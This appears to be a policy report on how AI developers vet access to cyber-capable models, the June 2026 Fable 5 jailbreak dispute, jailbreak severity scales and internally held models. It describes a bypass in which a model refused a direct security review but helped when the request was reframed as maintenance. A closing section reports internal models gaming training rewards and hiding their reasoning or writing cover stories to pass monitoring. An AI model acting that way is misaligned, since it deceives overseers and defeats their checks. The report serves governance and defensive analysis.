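The companies say much less about how they weigh the evidence. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning an organization away: its business is not defensive, Anthropic cannot confirm its identity, someone might divert the model to another user, or a government might compel the organization to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Applicants cannot tell from either list how much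 each factor counts, or which countries' laws would count against them.

The rules are also vague about how serious a violation has to be before a user loses access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but its rules don't describe any way to appeal if it withdraws a user's access.

The right checks depend on which attackers the developer wants to keep out. Zhang suggests describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and patience. A passport check may stop a lone criminal who wants quick results, but it does much less against a government that can set up a real company and wait. Anthropic requires small testing firms without a recognized credential to have been in business for at least a year, which slows that tactic but doesn't prevent it.

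### How the programs grew

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organizations. When Anthropic added roughly 150 more in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly received access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

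Choosing partners by how many people an attack would affect directs the model to software where one repair protects the most people, but it also favors large organizations. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, so the roughly 200 members were at most about 0.1% of them.

OpenAI started with broader access. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February and announced that it would expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams one week after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate. But OpenAI first gave its more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber,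 to a limited group, so it still had to choose among defenders.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access levels differed in May. The public GPT-5.5 would not write a working exploit for a published security flaw. Vetted defenders could get the exploit so they could test their fix. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, would run the attack against a live website.

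In August, OpenAI reorganized the program into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It tested how often each version completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The results appear in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
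| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue approval removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is almost useless for writing exploits because the model itself still refuses nearly all such requests. Approval may help a lot with everyday defense, which this test didn't measure. A developer that reports how many people it has approved should therefore also report what each access level lets them do.

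On October 6, Anthropic introduced its three tiers and moved Glasswing members to the highest one, Specialized Access. The lowest, Defense Access, is open to individuals and includes the restricted Mythos models, but safeguards still block penetration testing and exploit development. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. The word "vetted" could apply to a hand-picked maker of critical software in April, and by December it could also apply to a freelancer who had shown a passport and described their work.

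By then, Anthropic let verified individuals use Mythos 5.2, its most capable restricted model for cybersecurity, with reduced cyber safeguards. OpenAI was stricter in this respect. It kept standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users and did not let individuals apply for Red. This doesn't show whose policy was riskier, because the models and the remaining safeguards differed.

### Slower progress in biology

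Biologists waited longer than security teams for access to stronger models. In August, Anthropic still limited professional researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, though it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers stronger ones. Anthropic developed the program with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on September 1, says the program gives approved scientists a model with safeguards suited to professional research but does not say how Anthropic chose the first participants. By late November, researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

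OpenAI also relies heavily on institutions. According to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, access is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

AI developers have good reason to rely on institutions when deciding who gets access, because universities and laboratories already vet their researchers and review dangerous experiments. But independent researchers have no institution to vouch for them, and a developer learns more from a service agreement about who pays than about who is safe. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes combining identity checks with continued monitoring, as banks do to fight money laundering. Monitoring can catch trusted users who pass the checks and gradually turn to misuse, but without the checks it may not reveal who is responsible.

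### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The US government influenced the choice of users more directly when the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

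OpenAI first gave about 20 companies access to GPT‑5.6 on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, and it gives no criteria for choosing them. OpenAI released the model broadly thirteen days later, on July 9.

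OpenAI wanted to learn during the preview whether its safeguards let legitimate users finish normal work. Twenty trusted companies can help answer that, but their experience reveals little about whether the safeguards stop criminals, because the government and OpenAI had chosen companies that were unlikely to be criminals. A developer that wants evidence about misuse before a broad release also needs testers who try to attack the model.

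### The 30-day retention rule

Anthropic keeps customers' prompts to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days to catch attacks spread over many requests. It then deletes them automatically, unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them longer.

The rule caused problems for businesses that had negotiated contracts under which Anthropic stored none of their data. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the June rule overrode those contracts for traffic to these models, with no way to opt out. A law firm or hospital might then have to either give up the best model or let Anthropic store confidential material. The Stack reports that the policy put off some business customers. Firms that use Anthropic's API can reduce the problem by turning on retention for a single workspace and keeping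 confidential work out of it, as Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains.

In September, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated monitoring still checks them. By default, the customer's staff do any human review. Large banks helped design it. They wanted to settle who would hold the data and encryption keys, and when a person could look at the records, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

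This works well for privacy, but it is weaker against misuse from inside the customer's company. If a senior employee is the attacker, the people reviewing the evidence may be that person's colleagues. Anthropic could reduce this risk by requiring customers to report certain alerts and having an outside auditor check a sample.

The new monitoring system was not generally available by early December. Until it is, some organizations with an exemption can use even the restricted models without Anthropic keeping any records. Anthropic can still block their requests as they arrive, but it loses evidence it considers important enough to require from everyone else. It should probably give these customers narrower permissions until the new monitoring works. OpenAI is stricter with its restricted model GPT-6 Cyber, which projects without data retention can use only after setting up a system called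 Private Safety Processing.

### Whether defenders had enough time

The defenders' head start helps with any one flaw only if, before attackers have equally good models, someone finds and confirms the flaw, the software's maintainers write a patch, and users install it.

In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The first signs came sooner, on June 26, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview 80 days earlier. But OpenAI sold its model with safeguards, so attackers could not freely use all of its abilities.

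A downloadable model gives a better estimate of when defenders' head start ended. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, performed about as well as the newer Mythos 5 on several practice networks. Defenders therefore had about seven months at most for that kind of attack. They may have longer for new exploits, which take a different skill.

The developers have published more about flaws found than about flaws fixed:

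| Work | Flaws reported | What is known about repairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex Security, by April 14 | More than 3,000 critical and high-severity | The tool contributed to fixing them |
| Glasswing partners, by June 2 | More than 10,000 critical and high-severity | Anthropic said checking, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, by August 10 | More than 400 in one operating system kernel | OpenAI was still working with others to repair them |
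| GPT-5.6-Cyber on Chrome's V8 engine | Two that an attacker could combine | Google repaired the one OpenAI describes in detail |

To repair 10,000 flaws, maintainers would have to fix about 385 a week for six months or about 190 a week for a year, even if nobody found any more. Some projects could manage their share, but many others rely on volunteers.

A patch can help attackers until users install it, as Epoch AI's Firefox exploits showed. The most important number is therefore how many affected machines have the patch installed, which the published totals don't include.

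The early access program helped, since partners found thousands of serious flaws and maintainers repaired some of the most important ones. But the evidence does not show that most patches reached users before similar models spread. OpenAI's unfinished kernel repairs in August and the wave of new disclosures in October suggest that many did not.

### Risks of selective access, and the replies

An attacker can avoid vetting by stealing an approved account. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore require stronger login security, and Anthropic makes some access keys expire within seven days. Defense Access still allows login methods that an attacker could get past with a fake sign-in page, but Anthropic will require phishing-resistant ones from December 15. Anthropic checks some settings automatically but relies on organizations to confirm other requirements, such as background checks. Random audits would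 give it better evidence that organizations meet them.

Approved staff can also misuse a model, and even a low rate matters in a large program. If one user in 1,000 misused it each year, a program with 200 organizations of 75 users each would have about 15 cases of misuse a year. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organization and Specialized Access to 25, and only members of the team named in the application can join. Each test also needs advance permission from someone with authority over the system being tested. These limits are sensible, but Anthropic can rarely check that permission itself, so it still needs good monitoring.

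Large organizations and American ones have had an advantage. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organizations, and the US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. The government can also take access away. When it lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it kept the option of reimposing them, a power some European lawmakers called a "kill switch", according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic can reply that it started with software used all over the world, so foreign users benefit from the repairs. That is true for shared software such as browsers, but not for a program that only a hospital in Brazil uses. The company says it plans to approve more foreign organizations.

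Small defenders and researchers can now apply for Defense Access, but they often lack the credentials for higher tiers. Anthropic mainly addresses this by giving people the results of a restricted model's work without letting them prompt it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that return only a list of flaws or suggested patches. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for organizations securing open-source software. The limited products are much safer than direct access, but an attacker could still scan a copy of someone else's open-source code and use the suggested patch as a guide to the flaw. Anthropic's own scanning tool was available only to customers on its Enterprise plan, so it did little for small teams.

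Developers also have a commercial reason to keep access scarce. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets both companies make money from models they consider dangerous. Security vendors with access can build products that their competitors can't match. However, both companies' programs have grown, and OpenAI says that buying its services does not guarantee approval. Anthropic has cut its prices from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2. Falling prices and more users are evidence against deliberate scarcity, but they don't show that the companies choose fairly among rivals.

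Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies define the access tiers, which would reduce this conflict of interest. These bodies would also need to publish their criteria. The GPT-5.6 preview shows that involving a government does not by itself make the choice of users more transparent.

### Three applicants under the same rules

Consider three invented applicants to Anthropic's program in December 2026.

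| | Hospital | Freelance tester | Unknown foreign firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Investigating malware on its own network | Breaking into clients' websites with permission | "Security research" for unnamed clients |
| Identity | Registered hospital | Passport and live selfie | Company registered four months ago |
| Evidence | Named security team and a clear description of its work | Several flaws publicly credited to the tester | A screenshot and a LinkedIn profile |
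| Tier requested | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Red Team Access |
| Likely decision | Approve | Approve Defense Access only | Refuse Red Team Access |

The hospital has an ordinary defensive need, and Anthropic can confirm its identity. It doesn't need Specialized Access, and running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify it for that tier. If it wants outside experts to test its network by attacking it, the testing firm has to apply. The hospital should also keep patient records out of the workspace where Anthropic retains data.

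The freelancer is skilled and easy to identify, but Anthropic does not give individuals Red Team Access. Defense Access would cover independent bug hunting but not breaking into clients' websites. The freelancer could register a company and apply again. One route requires a credential in the company's own name, such as a recent credit in the public CVE catalog of software flaws. Without one, the company must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers, which rules out someone who works alone. The company would also need separate approval to serve clients.

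This restriction excludes freelancers, even though a capable one may be safer than a careless employee at a large firm. It would be fairer to let an individual use the higher tier for one named job, after the client confirms the dates and the systems to test.

The foreign firm does not qualify because Anthropic can't verify its work and it is too new for the small-firm route. Anthropic should also refuse an American company with the same evidence. If the foreign firm later meets every other requirement, Anthropic may still worry that the firm's government could force it to hand over access. Anthropic should then name that legal risk and explain what would reduce it, so the firm can tell a justified concern from a preference for American customers. Until the firm qualifies, an approved testing company could do the work and give it only the finished report.

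### When to widen access

Neither company has published measurable conditions for moving an ability to a wider group. OpenAI wrote in May that it expected to broaden access as identity checks and monitoring improved, but it didn't say by how much. A developer could require all of these before the next expansion:

1. **Misuse is rare among current users.** If 3,000 approved users have a clean record, the true rate of misuse could still be about 1 in 1,000. If monitoring catches only half of all misuse, the limit rises to about 1 in 500. The developer can measure this by having testers misuse some approved accounts and counting how many it catches.
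2. **The next group resembles the current one, or the developer has tested the difference.** A clean record among banks is weak evidence about anonymous customers.
3. **The new users need direct access.** If a tool that returns only patches would meet their needs, the developer should offer that first.
4. **Maintainers can handle more reports.** A growing backlog of confirmed flaws suggests that the developer should pay for repairs before it adds more people searching.
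5. **The remaining safeguards hold.** Testers should start with the access the new group would get and try to reach the abilities that the developer still wants to withhold.

If attackers can already download an equally capable model, the developer can accept weaker evidence on these points, because withholding the ability protects people less. The developer should expand either the group of users or what they may do, not both at once, so that it can tell what caused any increase in misuse.

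### When to take access back

Cutting off everyone also stops defenders in the middle of their repairs, as the June suspension of Anthropic's models did. The response should therefore match the problem:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone steals or misuses one account | Suspend it and examine its records |
| An organization cannot show that it meets the security rules | Suspend the organization until it can |
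| Several attackers pass the same identity check | Stop new approvals in that tier and recheck existing members |
| Users of one tier can reach abilities reserved for a higher one | Restore stricter safeguards for the whole tier |
| A new model is much more capable | Keep members on the old model until the developer has reviewed the tier |

On Anthropic's developer platform, an organization that exceeds the user limit for a higher tier loses program access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

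Anthropic is less careful about upgrades than OpenAI. When it introduced the tiers in October, it said they would include new models as it released them. Someone approved for Mythos 5.1 can therefore get a more dangerous model without Anthropic reconsidering whether the old checks are enough. OpenAI requires even organizations that already have Daybreak Red to get separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

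## When a flaw is reported after release

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a US government order led the company to withdraw the model from all customers. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was and had no agreed method for settling the question.

### From the launch to the suspension

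According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government several times about the planned launch, and the government had not objected. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found the bypass and promptly told Anthropic.

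On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's best models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

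Accounts of what happened on June 12 conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and offered no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

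| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| June 11 | Amazon tells US officials about the bypass |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| June 16 | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
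| June 30 | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). US rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

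Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Other specialists pointed out that customers use these models remotely, which export rules do not cover, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

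### The government's reasons

The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, but Reuters saw a copy. Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too.

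Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. One accused the company of "recklessness," according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to the company said Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

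Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the fullest on-the-record explanation in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the AI testing center in another part of the department. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review.

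The bypass was probably not the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had told officials that it was giving about 50 organizations access to Mythos in addition to the 111 that the administration had approved. The order also covered Mythos 5, which vetted partners already used without the cyber safeguards. The bypass gave these partners nothing new, so it alone cannot explain why they lost access.

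### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but helped when they presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

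Moussouris considered this everyday defensive work. She argued that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at repairing software. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, so their letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the bypass was.

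On June 12, Anthropic described the results as a few minor, already known flaws. On June 30, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It still called the bypass a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. But Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities it wants Fable 5's classifiers to block. By that standard, the safeguards seem to have failed at least once, even if the exploit was of little use to an attacker.

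### Repeating the test on weaker models

To find out whether the bypass had given the researchers anything special, Anthropic tried the same work on less capable models. It named these examples:

| Model | Found the same flaws | Reproduced the one exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not named | Yes |
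| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not named | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Not named | Yes |

Every model Anthropic tested reproduced the exploit, which is good evidence that nobody needed Fable 5 to get the results in Amazon's report. Anyone could already use several of these models, and one of them, Kimi K2.7, comes from a Chinese company that an order to Anthropic could not affect.

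The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that the government had put no similar controls on GPT-5.5. An administration official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That would be a good reason to treat Fable 5 differently if the bypass also worked on harder tasks, because the same bypass is more dangerous on a more capable model only if it gets that model to use its extra ability.

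Anthropic's comparison cannot settle this because the researchers used fairly easy targets. A better test would combine the bypass with tasks that separate Mythos 5 from older models. In Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, Mythos 5 without safeguards wrote full exploits in 88% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 with the bypass scored about 9%, the technique would add almost nothing, but a score close to 88% would make the bypass serious, however trivial Amazon's own examples were. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its account does not describe such a test.

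Anthropic also did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. Training-data contamination may have helped the weaker models with the publicly known flaws, though not with the planted ones.

The comparison also doesn't cover other bypasses. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said on June 12 that none of the possible jailbreaks disclosed to it had given any help specific to Mythos. Outsiders would need the other companies' reports to judge who was right.

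### The new classifier and what it cost

Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that still get through lack enough detail to help an attacker. The level of detail matters because an attacker who retries often enough will probably get an answer. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, and a small variation might get past the classifier more often.

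Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, a user who triggers the new classifier can still get the help that Amazon's researchers got. The fix could therefore do little to stop users from reproducing the results in the report. It would improve security mainly if the technique could also have unlocked help with harder tasks.

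The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding and debugging, as Anthropic acknowledged. The AI data company Mercor ran its tests again after the model returned and published the results in Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*:

| Test | June version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, software engineering overall | About 65% | 54.8% |
| APEX-SWE, integration tasks | 61.3% | 59.3% |
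| APEX-SWE, diagnosing faults in running systems | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all the loss was in diagnosing faults. This is a form of debugging, which Anthropic lists among the benign uses it does not want to block. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on the software test fell by about half, from roughly 20 points to 9.5. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and these results suggest she was largely right. Customers lost a noticeable part of what they were paying for so that Anthropic could block help that was available from older models.

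Some independent evidence suggests that the safeguards were strong after the return. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards held in tests the research group FAR.AI published in July, while testers broke those of two rival models for under $300 each.

### Why the government lifted the controls

According to Anthropic, testers at CAISI, which is part of the department that ordered the restrictions, considered even the safeguards Amazon had bypassed "extraordinarily strong". The order is consistent with that praise only if officials wanted more than strong safeguards. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts that officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present.

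The government's account is less detailed. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models and said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not mention CAISI's tests, the new classifier or the bypass. Fox Business noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

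Lutnick's letter of June 30 gives a partial answer. Sobhan reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. These commitments are reasonable, but a developer can't tell from them how serious a bypass has to be before the government orders another suspension.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

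Anthropic argued that the dispute had been hard to resolve partly because the industry had no common way to grade a jailbreak. In early July, it published a draft scale that it was developing with its Project Glasswing partners, including Amazon. The scale has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speedup for experts |
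| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single flaw | Many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

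Anthropic distinguishes skill at hacking from skill at using AI models. Its first axis measures whether the output would help a hacking expert, and its third measures how good the attacker has to be at prompting. The capability gain is lower if an expert has to sort a few good answers from many bad ones.

The scorer begins with capability gain. If it is zero, the jailbreak is rated "informational" (CJS-0), however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the scorer adds the four scores, and the total determines whether the level is low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior across many hacking tasks would be CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

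A developer can raise the calculated level but not lower it. It might do so if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. This discretion is important because the scores are added, so a secret jailbreak that finds one devastating flaw would lose points for being narrow and hard to obtain.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, but attackers now have better alternatives.

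By this reasoning, the Amazon bypass would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything in the report. But the stopping rule can underrate a bypass. Careful researchers often demonstrate a bypass on old or planted flaws because this is safer and easier to check. Other tools can usually find those flaws too, so the demonstration may score zero even if the same technique would work on flaws that only the best model can find. A developer should therefore try the technique on hard tasks before scoring its capability gain as zero.

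*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a different set of four axes. Two of them, universality and diffusion, resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. The third, unlocks, measures how dangerous the resulting content is. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic has no separate axis for depth, although its classifiers give special attention to long tasks. Depth would be a useful addition because single answers are much easier to obtain than a complete attack.

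The industry had not settled on a final scale by autumn. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own rating system, which grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

### When the developer scores its own failures

A developer that grades a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in a low score, because a high one can mean an expensive repair, lost sales or a government order. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it judged the Amazon report to be minor. The rule against lowering a calculated level does not help much, because the developer also chooses the four scores, and a single zero on the first axis ends the process.

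Anthropic may still have been right about the report. Moussouris agreed with the company, although it had chosen her to read the report. The other parties were not neutral either. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models and had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and also sold cloud services to governments.

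CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process for handling reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, assess its severity and respond in proportion. This would be a clear improvement on a phone call followed by a 90-minute deadline. The testers should also publish their severity scores and the reasons for them, but not the jailbreak technique.

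Developers can make their own scoring more credible without waiting for the government. The person who reported the jailbreak could score it separately, and an outside tester could examine any large disagreement. Anthropic launched a program for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. If Anthropic also published how many submissions it assigned to each level, outsiders could see whether it was dismissing most as CJS-0 and ask to check a sample.

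### A procedure for responding to a reported bypass

The Fable 5 case suggests seven steps for the developer:

1. **Reproduce it.** Get the exact prompts and answers from the person who found the bypass. Run them many times on the system that customers use, and record how often they work. On June 12, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, so a written report from the government should be part of any future demand.
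2. **Compare it with the baseline.** Give the same tasks to other available models, at similar cost. Then use the bypass on harder tasks that only the unprotected model does well.
3. **Contain it.** Redirect the affected kind of request to a weaker model, and search stored traffic for anyone who has already used the technique. If the first two steps will take more than a few hours, do this before they are finished. Anthropic plans to start emergency measures for the most severe jailbreaks once it has confirmed their severity, which could be too late if confirmation takes days.
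4. **Inform the people affected.** Tell government testers and any other developer whose models have the same weakness. Tell customers which work the temporary measures will disrupt, but keep the technique private.
5. **Fix it.** Train the safeguards on variations of the technique as well as the original. Measure how much harmless work the repair blocks, because a repair that removes a fifth of the model's value for debugging may cost more than the bypass did.
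6. **Retest it.** Ask the original finder and a new team to break the repaired system, including the model that answers blocked requests. Publish the rate at which the safeguards block the technique and the rate at which they block legitimate work.
7. **Decide on withdrawal.** Take the model away from everyone if the bypass gives serious help that attackers can't get elsewhere, if they have the technique or could soon find it, and if no narrower measure stops them. Say at the same time what evidence would bring the model back.

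The public evidence about Amazon's bypass does not meet the conditions in the last step. Weaker models could do the same work, and Anthropic could have sent most cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while it investigated. The government may have had stronger evidence from the other companies that contacted it. If so, it could have shown Anthropic that evidence in confidence on June 12 and allowed it a day or two to contain the problem before ordering anything broader.

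## When the strongest model stays inside the company

A developer can also withhold its strongest model from all customers, even those it has vetted. The main worry may then be that the model itself will misbehave, such as by deceiving its users or breaking out of a test environment, which vetting customers does not prevent.

Staff can also use an unreleased model to build its successor, for example by having it write code and run experiments. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress can accelerate, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. A company may therefore gain by keeping its best model in-house, but a hidden flaw in that model could affect the models it helps build.

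Safety testing has mostly focused on public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this with the testing of cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, whereas an AI model can do harm before anyone buys it. Amos Toh's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) likewise argues that safeguards have to cover risky uses inside companies.

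Companies don't always put the same safeguards on their internal models as on their products. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Some of this is unavoidable, because developers have to switch safeguards off to measure dangerous abilities, but an employee who uses the model for ordinary programming doesn't need them off.

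### What employees told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that in November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The Axios article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

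Part of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. A more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Researchers used to catch some of this by reading the reasoning models write before acting. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to pass monitoring. If so, a good result on an alignment test is weaker evidence of alignment than it was a year earlier.

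Outsiders cannot check anonymous accounts of secret tests, but there is public evidence that the internal models are much stronger. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The companies, as Mills quotes them, also don't dispute the employees' description. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

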